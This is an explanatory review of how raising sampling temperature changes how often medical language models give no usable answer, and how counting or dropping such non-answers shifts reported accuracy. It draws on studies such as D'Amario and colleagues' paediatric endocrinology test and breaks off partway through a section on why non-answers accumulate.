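# Non-answers from medical language models at higher sampling temperatures, and how they change measured accuracy

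## What temperature does, and what counts as a non-answer

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers usually test medical models on exam questions with known answers, and because chance affects each reply, careful evaluators ask each question several times. Suppose two evaluators score the same 1,000 outputs, from 100 questions with ten runs each. In 600 outputs the model picks one of the listed options, and 480 of those picks are correct. The other 400 are non-answers, in which the model calls the case unclear, recommends seeing a doctor, or breaks off mid-sentence without picking an option. Both evaluators do the arithmetic correctly, but one divides 480 by all 1,000 outputs and reports an accuracy of 48%, while the other drops the non-answers, divides 480 by 600 and reports 80%.

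The disagreement matters in studies of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word). Some models give a usable answer far less often at higher temperatures. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports this for one model in a paediatric endocrinology test. For such models, the gap between the two evaluators' figures changes with temperature.

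### From scores to text

A model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far; the vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" has a probability of 44% and "the" 33%. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The software never revises a token, so all later predictions depend on each pick.

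Temperature, written T, enters just before the softmax. The software divides every logit by T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a reply has reached "The answer is" and only three tokens could follow: "B" with a logit of 2, "C" with 1 and "unclear" with 0. At T = 1.0 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probability of "B" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax gives 6.67, 3.33 and 0 at T = 0.3, and 1, 0.5 and 0 at T = 2.0.

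| Next token | Logit | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 96.4% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| C | 1 | 3.4% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| unclear | 0 | 0.1% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so "B" is 28 times as likely as "C" at T = 0.3, 2.7 times at T = 1.0 and 1.6 times at T = 2.0. Over the same range, the probability of "Unclear" rises from about one in 800 to nearly one in five. In a real vocabulary, the tokens that become more likely might be other answers, hedges or nonsense, depending on the model and the text so far.

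The same odds formula implies that a given T can produce different amounts of randomness in two models. If one model's logits lie twice as far apart as another's, it behaves at T = 2.0 just as the other does at T = 1.0. Labels such as "high" and "low" are therefore loose. The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet), in its guidance page *Temperature (degree of variation)*, classes 0.1 to 0.3 as low and 0.8 to 1.0 as high, and recommends lower temperatures for medical applications. Yet a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged and is the ordinary setting for some models. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran each model at its developer's recommended settings where these existed. The temperatures they list range from 0.0 for the medical model MedGemma 27B to 1.0 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

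### Greedy decoding and truncation

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one, so software generally treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In the example above, greedy decoding yields "B" every time.

At higher temperatures, evaluators often also restrict which tokens can be drawn. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that unrestricted sampling goes wrong because of an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together probable enough to be drawn regularly and derail the text. Truncation removes this tail. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus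 sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and draws from those tokens.

The effect of temperature depends on how sampling is truncated. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1.0, "B" and "C" together reach 91%, so "unclear" is excluded and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. At T = 2.0 the same pair reaches only 81%, so "unclear" can be sampled again. This assumes that the software applies temperature first; in the reverse order, the cut would not depend on T. Top-k with k = 2 would exclude "unclear" at every temperature, because temperature does not change the ranking. Reporting temperature without the truncation settings therefore does not fully specify how random a test was. D'Amario and colleagues report all three settings, with temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, top-k at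 75 and top-p at 0.9.

Greedy decoding may not remove chance altogether. Jurafsky and Martin write that it always produces the same string from the same context if the model's probabilities are the same, but in practice these often differ slightly. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in running these models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the total rounds back down to 1 each time.

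Several things besides the prompt can change the order of additions or the rounding. In high-speed software, the order depends on the size of the job, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains, so a prompt processed alone may produce a different output from the same prompt processed in a batch with others. The lab Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies this as the main cause of such differences in models that run on a company's servers, where the batch size varies with the load. The type and number of graphics processors, the software version and the number format also matter. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces differences between two 16-bit formats to steps at which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable.

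Such tiny errors can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of one prompt at the token where they diverge. In one run "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other "have" leads "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each run then continues from a different text, so a difference in the last digits of a probability can lead to a different reply. Greedy decoding is best treated as nearly repeatable, and an evaluator who uses it as the baseline in a temperature study should not assume that a second run would match the first word for word.

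### The usual medical test

Most medical evaluations of this sort use multiple-choice exam questions. *What Disease does this Patient Have* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a widely used collection of questions from real and mock licensing exams for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Its English part has 12,723 questions, each with one right and three wrong options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Many questions describe a patient, such as a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

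The evaluator gives the model a prompt containing the question, its options and an instruction about the form of the reply. These instructions vary in strictness. The baseline prompt in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) asks only for a single choice in a fixed format, such as Answer("C"). D'Amario and colleagues used a looser instruction, asking for the most likely option and the reasoning behind it in one paragraph. In both cases the model returns free text, so it can write anything, including a reply that ignores the options.

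A person or a program must then find the chosen letter in that text. D'Amario and colleagues had three people read the replies and consulted clinicians on the difficult ones. Larger tests rely on a program. In early trials, Warner and colleagues noticed that correct answers were being marked wrong because of their formatting, so they wrote a more tolerant grader. It strips out leftover reasoning, then looks for each of these in turn until it finds one: a reply that consists only of the letter, a letter at the start, a letter near a phrase such as "the answer is", a letter towards the end with no "not" beside it, or the full wording of an option in the first or last sentence. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that it still marks a reply wrong if the correct answer is in the middle of a paragraph.

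A grading program that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" marks a response "incorrect" whether the model chose a wrong option, chose no option, or chose the right option in words the program could not recognize. An evaluator who keeps only those grades cannot tell the three cases apart afterwards.

### Four kinds of output without an answer

A non-answer is any output from which no single answer can be read, whatever the cause. A wrong answer, such as the wrong drug, still counts as an answer. It helps to distinguish three kinds of non-answer. An abstention states that the model does not know or cannot decide. A refusal declines to answer on grounds of safety, policy or the model's role. A failed output is incoherent, cut off, contradictory or in an unreadable format.

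In an invented test question, a 62-year-old man on four medicines develops a dry cough, and the model must pick the most likely cause from (A) amlodipine, (B) lisinopril, (C) metformin and (D) atorvastatin. The correct answer is B. Invented replies of each kind might read as follows.

| Kind of output | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Answer | "B. Lisinopril often causes a dry cough." |
| Non-answer (general) | "A dry cough has many causes, among them infection, asthma and some medicines." |
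| Abstention | "I cannot tell from this history which of the four drugs is responsible." |
| Refusal | "I'm not able to advise on prescribed medicines. Please consult your doctor." |
| Failed output | "The answer is B, because metformin is the usual cause, so the answer is C." |

The general non-answer in the table is fluent and true, but it counts as a non-answer because it leaves the question unanswered. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the narrower categories, since it expresses no uncertainty, contains no refusal and isn't garbled.

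Different kinds of non-answer call for different judgments. An abstention may be the right response to an unclear case, but a reply that contradicts itself is hard to justify. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) argues that in safety-critical uses, the ability to abstain when uncertain is as vital as accuracy. Some of its tests include an option such as "I don't know" among the listed answers. A model that selects this option has abstained, even though a program can extract a clear letter from its reply.

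Published work classifies non-answers differently from the table, so figures are hard to compare, and a "40% abstention rate" could describe either a cautious model or a broken one. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, and its examples include expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals over potential harm. All three of the narrower kinds in the table could count as abstentions under that definition. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions that have no good answer, is closer to the narrow sense. Its examples include "I don't know" and "I can't say", but it also counts replies that point out a flaw in the question. D'Amario and colleagues classify replies by form, with one label for those that select two or more options and another, "Hallucinate or None", for conflicting, missing or ambiguous selections.

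### Three rates and how they fit together

Let N be the number of outputs, A the number that contain one readable answer, and C the number of correct answers. Three rates follow:

- Answer rate = A / N. Other names for it are coverage and, in D'Amario and colleagues' tables, the percentage of usable responses.
- Overall accuracy = C / N. Non-answers stay in the denominator and so count as not correct.
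- Accuracy when answering = C / A. Non-answers drop out. If the model never answers, this rate has no value.

Since C / N = (A / N) × (C / A), the three obey a simple identity:

overall accuracy = answer rate × accuracy when answering

Of the two evaluators who scored the 1,000 outputs, one reported overall accuracy (0.48) and the other reported accuracy when answering (0.80). Overall accuracy is the share of outputs that contain an answer multiplied by accuracy when answering, or 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. It can never exceed accuracy when answering, and the two are equal only if the model always answers or is never right. The gap between them is accuracy when answering multiplied by the share of non-answers, here 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

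Now suppose that those outputs came from a high temperature, and that the evaluators also have 1,000 outputs from a low one.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outputs with an answer | 960 | 600 |
| Correct answers | 720 | 480 |
| Answer rate | 96% | 60% |
| Accuracy when answering | 75% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 48% |

At the higher temperature, the model's measured accuracy falls by 24 points if the evaluator counts every output, but rises by five if the evaluator drops non-answers. Reporting the answer rate with either figure would let a reader work out the other and see that the main change was in how often the model answered.

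## What has been observed when the temperature is raised

The clearest case of a medical model that stops giving usable answers as the temperature rises comes from D'Amario and colleagues' test on paediatric endocrinology. They took 100 five-option questions from a self-assessment programme for specialists in children's hormone disorders and dropped nine that depended on images. Random guessing would get about 18 of the remaining 91 right. They first tested six openly available medical models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Even the best, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, got only 35% right with greedy decoding.

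The temperature experiment used four models, each of which had given a readable answer to at least 97% of the questions under greedy decoding. The researchers ran each model ten times on every question at T = 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, producing 910 outputs per model at each temperature and 10,920 in all. They had planned to have GPT-4o sort the outputs, but its classifications were too inconsistent, so people read them instead, taking about an hour for every 91 replies.

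The readers gave each reply one of seven labels: a letter from A to E, "Multiple Selection", or "Hallucinate or None". The table shows how often they used "Hallucinate or None" and the answer rate, which excludes both those replies and the few multiple selections.

| Model | "Hallucinate or None", T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Answer rate, T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
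| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 5 | 12 | 17 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 100% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Diabetica-7B | 8 | 12 | 53 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| Meditron3-8B | 26 | 39 | 476 | 97.0% | 95.7% | 47.0% |

Meditron3-8B gained 13 non-answers between T = 0.3 and T = 0.6, and another 437 between T = 0.6 and T = 1.0. Diabetica-7B's non-answers also increased mostly above T = 0.6, but the increase was much smaller. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's increase, from 5 to 17, is small enough that it might be due to chance. If all the outputs were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times, but ten runs of one question are not independent, so the evidence for a real increase is weaker than that.

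HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and Meditron3-8B are both based on the same general model, Llama 3.1 8B. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0, the answer rate of one fell by about one percentage point, while that of the other fell by fifty. Because the two models have the same size and basic design, the difference must come from their later medical training or from how each responded to the test's prompt and software settings.

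The number of correct answers stayed level for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and fell for the other three models, most sharply for Meditron3-8B. Missing answers alone could account for much of Meditron3-8B's drop. Under greedy decoding, it answered 89 questions and got 30 right, an accuracy of about 34% on the questions it answered. If that accuracy had held at T = 1.0, where the model answered 47% of questions, its overall accuracy would have been 0.47 × 0.34, or about 16%. That is about half its score under greedy decoding and below the 20% expected from blind guessing.

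D'Amario and colleagues also summarise the ten runs of each question by their majority result. At T = 1.0, this was "Hallucinate or None" for 71 of Meditron3-8B's 91 questions (78%), although only 52% of its outputs had that label. A caption in the paper describes consistency in terms of a majority result that occurred at least seven times in ten. The 71 questions cannot all have met that threshold, because that would require at least 497 such outputs (71 × 7) and there were only 476. A threshold of six would fit, since it requires at least 426, and so would a rule that takes the most frequent result.

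If each question is classified by its most frequent result, non-answers are favored because they share one label, while answers are split among five letters. Suppose ten runs produce four non-answers, two As, two Bs, a C and a D. The question then counts as a non-answer, even though the model picked an option in six runs. The share of outputs, 52%, is the safer figure to quote.

Stricter readers would have counted many more failed outputs from Diabetica-o1 at every temperature. Its replies often began coherently and then ran on into invented conversations, new exam questions, emojis or fragments of code, but the readers judged only the first part. On that basis the model had a perfect answer rate under greedy decoding, although the researchers classed only 12 of its 91 replies as fully interpretable and 34 as cut off.

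### Did Meditron3-8B become reluctant?

D'Amario and colleagues write that Meditron3-8B became "more reluctant" to give a final answer as the temperature rose. Taken literally, that means more abstentions or refusals, which the label cannot show because it covers missing, ambiguous and contradictory selections alike. A reply that asks for more blood tests before deciding, a reply that picks B and then argues for C, and a page of nonsense would all have counted toward the 476.

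The researchers explain that the label partly reflects how hard it was for readers without specialist training to tell "valid but non-assertive medical verbiage" from subtle medical errors, so hedged replies probably do make up some of the total. They saw similar hesitation in MedFound-7B, which tended to suggest a wide range of further tests before committing to an answer when it was not producing invented content. But MedFound-7B was run with greedy decoding, and 72 of its 91 replies were labelled "Hallucinate or None". A model can therefore have a higher share of non-answers without sampling than Meditron3-8B had at T = 1.0.

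Other details suggest a fragile set-up at least as much as caution. Given a second prompt that asked for much the same thing in slightly different words, Meditron3-8B produced no output, again with greedy decoding. A cautious model would be expected to write something cautious, so an empty reply looks more like a fault in how the prompt, the model and the software worked together. A similar fault could have contributed to the result at T = 1.0.

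All the runs also used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. A reply that has discussed options A to E has to repeat one of those letters to name its choice, and the penalty makes that less likely. All four models had the same penalty, so it cannot by itself explain why only one of them collapsed, though it may have affected some models more than others.

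Meditron3-8B was unstable well before it stopped answering. At T = 0.3 it still gave an answer in 97% of runs, but it picked the same option in all ten runs for only two of the 91 questions, while HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did so for 25. The researchers repeated the greedy test on a second computer with a different graphics card and a newer version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on such cards. Meditron3-8B gave the same result on 45% of questions, compared with 60% to 75% for the other three models. Since small disturbances were already changing its choices, a general breakdown is at least as plausible an explanation for its non-answers at higher temperatures as growing caution.

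At T = 1.0, more than half of Meditron3-8B's outputs contained no single readable choice. Sorting the 476 replies by kind would show how many were abstentions. Repeating the test without the repetition penalty, and at a few temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, would show whether the jump is due to the model or to this set-up. The code is public, but the question bank is not. No replication appears to have been published, so the result comes from one model in one experiment.

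### When "Unknown" is one of the options

Meditron3-8B had no listed way to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" to the possible answers so that their models could abstain. They drew 500 questions, each with a definite correct answer, from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets, FLD and FOLIO, contain logic problems in which the model decides from a set of statements whether a conclusion is true or false. The other four contain ordinary questions with four options, and one of them, MedQA, consists of medical licensing questions. The table shows how often three commercial models chose "Unknown".

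| Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (true/false logic) | 42.4% | 69.4% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO (true/false logic) | 19.4% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| LogiQA (four-option logic) | 3.6% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| ARC (science) | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

On the true/false logic problems, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Relabelling the logic problems' answers as A, B and C made little difference, so the answer labels did not cause the larger drop.

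Adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy on MedQA by 1.6 to 2.9 points. For two of the models, abstention cannot explain the whole drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 1.6 points but chose "Unknown" in only 0.6% of cases, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 2.9 points but chose it in 1.0%. The rest of the drop must have come from the models switching from right options to wrong ones. One point is only five of the 500 questions, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of this.

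Ling and colleagues argue that much of the abstention on logic problems did not express real uncertainty. When they removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which models had chosen it, the models got 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model can solve a share *a* of these problems and guesses on the rest, its expected score is a + (1 − a)/2. A score of 0.66 gives an *a* of about 0.32, so the models could have solved about a third of the problems on which they abstained. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as offering "Unknown". One model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

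This may not carry over to medicine, because "Unknown" was originally a legitimate answer in both logic collections, meaning that the statements do not settle the conclusion either way. A model that chooses it may have made a logical mistake rather than abstained. When the models were asked to explain the choice, their explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that nobody could answer the problem. Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model would give the same explanation if it had wrongly concluded that the statements were insufficient. Licensing questions leave less room for that mistake, since the task is to choose the best of four listed options, one of which is always right.

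Ling and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on how often models answered "Unknown". They tried six settings from 0 to 2.0 on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and on a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and compared T = 0 with T = 2.0 for each model on two logic collections, FLD and FOLIO. The share of "Unknown" answers rose significantly in two of the four comparisons, by 5.2 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on FLD and by 7.4 points for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on FOLIO. The larger increase is about a fifth of the effect of adding the "Unknown" option. They did not vary temperature on MedQA, so its effect on the choice of "Unknown" for medical questions remains unmeasured.

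Ling and colleagues also took the logic problems on which a model had abstained and gave it each one three more times. In 66.1% of cases the model chose "Unknown" all three times. They would expect 8.2% if every problem in a collection were equally likely to produce an abstention on each attempt. That assumption is unrealistic, as some problems are harder than others, but the comparison shows that abstentions cluster on particular problems. If each of the selected problems had the same chance of another "Unknown", that chance would be about 87% per attempt, since 0.87 cubed is 0.66. The choice of questions can therefore matter more to an evaluation than the temperature. An evaluator who runs the same few questions many times also learns little about how often a model would abstain on others.

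### Tests that found stable accuracy or more errors

Most temperature tests report accuracy but do not count non-answers. When every output is scored, accuracy cannot be higher than the answer rate, so if a model scores 90%, at most 10% of its outputs can lack an answer. This limit does not hold if the test drops unreadable outputs before scoring.

Accuracy was also stable in several older results. On hospital records from 2023, Llama 3 70B predicted whether patients would die in hospital with about 90% accuracy at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.0. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less accurate, but their accuracy was also roughly constant. If unreadable replies were counted as wrong, at most about a tenth of Llama 3 70B's replies were non-answers at any of these temperatures.

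Renze and Guven tested nine models from 2022 to 2024 on multiple-choice exams and found no significant change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1.0 for any of them. In their most detailed test, they asked GPT-3.5 to answer 1,000 questions, including 100 from the medical collection MedMCQA, on which temperature again made no detectable difference. They compared all nine models on a shorter exam with only ten medical questions, too few to reveal a modest change in medical accuracy.

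Above 1.0, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly in Renze and Guven's experiment and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent. Almost every output at that setting must have been a failed output. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the experiment shows that a very high temperature can cause non-answers that are not cautious refusals.

In their results, Llama 2 7B did no better than random guessing overall, but that figure counts badly formatted outputs as errors. Of the model's outputs, 39% were badly formatted, 36% were well formatted but wrong, and the remaining 25% were correct. Excluding the badly formatted ones gives an accuracy when answering of 25 / 61, or 41%. We cannot tell from the accuracy curve alone whether the share of badly formatted outputs changed with temperature.

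Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, found a clear effect below 1.0, but in wrong answers rather than non-answers. They gave the May 2024 version of GPT-4o four emergency cases and ran each one 250 times at five temperatures. They told the model to give exactly three diagnoses in a fixed format, with the leading one first, and not to use words such as "possible" and "probable". The table shows how often the leading diagnosis was correct when the case included physical examination findings.

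| Case | T = 0 | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.75 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Myxoedema coma (severe thyroid failure) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection) | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 93.2% | 88.8% |
| Ascending cholangitis (bile duct infection) | 100% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
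| All four cases | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 89.4% |

The overall fall to 89.4% depends heavily on one case, the bile duct infection, which accounted for 74 of the 106 wrong leading diagnoses in 1,000 runs at T = 1.0. With a different set of four cases, average accuracy could easily have stayed flat or fallen much further. However, the number of different diagnoses GPT-4o listed rose in all four cases, from an average of 4.5 per case at T = 0 to about 26 at T = 1.0. It rose even for carbon monoxide poisoning, where the leading diagnosis never changed.

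A model that must name three diagnoses cannot abstain without breaking the rules. Jarrett and colleagues also ran the cases without the examination findings, which removed the jaundice and the tenderness under the ribs from the bile duct infection case. GPT-4o then named three diagnoses in each of 1,250 runs and never included the right one. We cannot determine from this design whether an explicit abstention option would have turned some of those errors into abstentions.

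Removing the examination from the thyroid case produced a different pattern. At T = 0, the correct diagnosis was always in the list but never first. At T = 1.0, it was first in 9.2% of runs but missing from the list in 17.2%. More randomness helps when a model's most likely answer is wrong, because the model sometimes gives another. Average accuracy can therefore stay level while accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others.

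Jarrett and colleagues left out temperatures above 1.0 because GPT-4o followed the instructions less well at those temperatures in preliminary trials. That was sensible for a study of diagnostic accuracy, but it also excluded the range in which this model was most likely to produce non-answers.

*From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) asked models whether a proposed drug was suitable for cancer patients whose tumours carried a particular genetic change. The models had to choose between "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" and "do not recommend", so they could abstain. The main experiment used T = 0 wherever a model allowed it. To check for chance variation, the researchers ran four models three times each at T = 1 on all 730 cases. The share of cases in which a model endorsed the drug differed by at most 4.8 percentage points between runs.

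This is good evidence that one run gives much the same total as another at T = 1, but weaker evidence about abstention. The researchers counted "strongly recommend" and "consider" as endorsement and the other two choices as non-endorsement, so a shift from "do not recommend" to "insufficient evidence" would not change the total. They also used each company's tools for forcing replies into a fixed structure, which leaves few ways for temperature to cause a failed output, and a pilot run produced no unreadable replies.

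*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 ways of choosing tokens in open-ended medical writing, using 100 examples each of translation, summarising, question answering, dialogue and image captioning. Methods without randomness did slightly better, with a median advantage of 0.003 on ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap in wording between a reply and a reference text. Beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, did best on average.

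The differences were larger for some combinations of model and task. On question answering, the medical model MedAlpaca 7B scored 0.38 with greedy decoding, 0.36 with temperature sampling and 0.31 with top-k sampling. The temperature sampling score is probably too favorable, because Presacan and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9 and kept the best result, but fixed T at 1 for top-k. A lower score might reflect non-answers, wrong answers or just different wording, and ROUGE cannot distinguish them. A reply that discusses the right disease without giving it as the answer could still score well.

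### Model size, task and temperature range

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on model size. The study tested 12 general-purpose models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, with between 1 billion and 71 billion parameters, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. Of the six abilities it measured, instruction following is the closest to giving an answer in the required form. Another model, GPT-3.5, judged how many of the separate requirements in each instruction a reply had met.

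Instruction following hardly changed up to T = 1.0. Above that it dropped abruptly, at lower temperatures for smaller models: between 1.0 and 1.3 for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, between 1.3 and 1.6 for those with 6 to 13 billion, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for those with 40 to 80 billion. On a reasoning test with three options, medium and large models did slightly better at 1.3 than at lower settings. A temperature that damages a model's ability to follow instructions may therefore leave its ability to pick the right option largely intact, in which case overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions diverge.

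Meditron3-8B does not fit these thresholds well. A model with 8 billion parameters should have held up until at least 1.3, yet it had lost half its answers by 1.0, while HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, of the same size, lost almost none. One difference between the experiments is the repetition penalty, which Li and colleagues left off in their main tests. When they varied it, the effect of temperature on instruction following changed more than when they varied top-k or top-p. Another difference is medical training, since they tested only general models.

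Other results at temperatures up to 1.0 also suggest that the particular model matters more than its size. Presacan and colleagues found no significant link between size and sensitivity to the decoding method among general models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, but they found that medical models were more sensitive than general ones. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that ministral-3 14B fell from 54% to 42% correct on engineering problems between T = 0 and T = 1, while the accuracy of two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The paper attributes the difference partly to the design of the Gemma models, for which temperatures above 1 are recommended for some tasks. It does not separate wrong answers from missing ones.

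The form of the task probably matters too. The large rise in non-answers at or below T = 1.0 occurred when the model wrote a free paragraph and people looked for a choice in it. Studies that required a fixed structure found errors or small shifts. But the free-paragraph test was also the one that used small medical models, so the task form, the models or both could explain the rise. Running Meditron3-8B with a required answer format, or a large general model with free paragraphs and human readers, would help separate these explanations.

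The evidence is strongest at low temperatures. Between 0.3 and 0.6, none of the four models that D'Amario and colleagues tested lost more than 1.3 points of its answer rate. Between 0.6 and 1.0, the losses ranged from less than one point to 49. Above 1.0, there are no comparable counts for medical questions, only the collapse of older general models and the "Unknown" experiment. The small changes in that experiment at T = 2.0 offer limited reassurance, because Ling and colleagues counted how often a model chose "Unknown", which leaves out incoherent replies. A 7-billion-parameter model might well produce many such replies at T = 2.0, if the thresholds found by Li and colleagues apply to it.

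There is also a gap in the evidence on models that reason at length before answering. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Renze and Guven tested none and that such models may respond to temperature differently. In the engineering tests, the one model with reasoning switched on, gpt-oss 20B, did better at higher temperatures. Some commercial models do not let users change the temperature. Ashrafi and Daneshjou had to run o4-mini and GPT-5 at their default settings, and Ling and colleagues added Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because some of their commercial models had no adjustable temperature. Outside evaluators can count non-answers from models with a fixed temperature, but cannot measure how temperature affects them.

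## Why more randomness can produce more non-answers

Nobody has established why Meditron3-8B stopped answering at T = 1.0. Higher temperature can produce non-answers in at least three ways: rare openings such as "I cannot tell" become more common, small risks of going astray add up over a long reply, and wandering replies reach the length limit before they name an option. The softmax formula alone gives the effect on openings. Calculating how the risks add up also requires assuming that every token carries a similar, independent risk. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) measured the wandering replies directly, but in general-purpose models rather than medical ones.

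### Rare openings become more common

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by naming an option or by declining, and that declining has probability p at T = 1. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At temperature T, the probability of declining is therefore

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p is 5% and T = 2, the formula uses the square roots of 0.05 and 0.95, which are 0.224 and 0.975. The probability of declining rises from 5% to 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.975), or about 19%.

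| Chance of declining at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 75% |

A higher temperature pulls the probabilities of declining and answering towards 50%, so declining becomes rarer on any question where it was the more likely opening. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of this kind in seven models. At T = 2.0, the models repeated on average 91.9% of the refusals they had given under greedy decoding.

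The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model's chance of declining at T = 1 is 5% on half the questions in a test and 90% on the other half, which gives an overall rate of 47.5%. At T = 2 the overall rate is 46.8%, even though the model declines almost four times as often on the first half. Ling and colleagues found that the overall rate of "Unknown" answers changed little up to T = 2.0, but larger changes on individual questions may have cancelled out.

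A single two-way choice cannot explain Meditron3-8B's results, because changing the temperature never moves an option's probability from one side of 50% to the other. "Hallucinate or None" replies made up 52% of the model's replies at T = 1.0. From that share, the formula gives about 58% at T = 0.3, but the actual share was 3%. The non-answers must have come from many different tokens, or from many points in the reply where it could go wrong.

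### Small risks over a long reply

If each token independently has a probability ε of derailing the reply, a reply of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − ε)^n. The table shows the result for three lengths.

| Risk per token (ε) | 10 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 99.8% | 92% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 67% | 22% |
| 0.002 | 98% | 45% | 5% |

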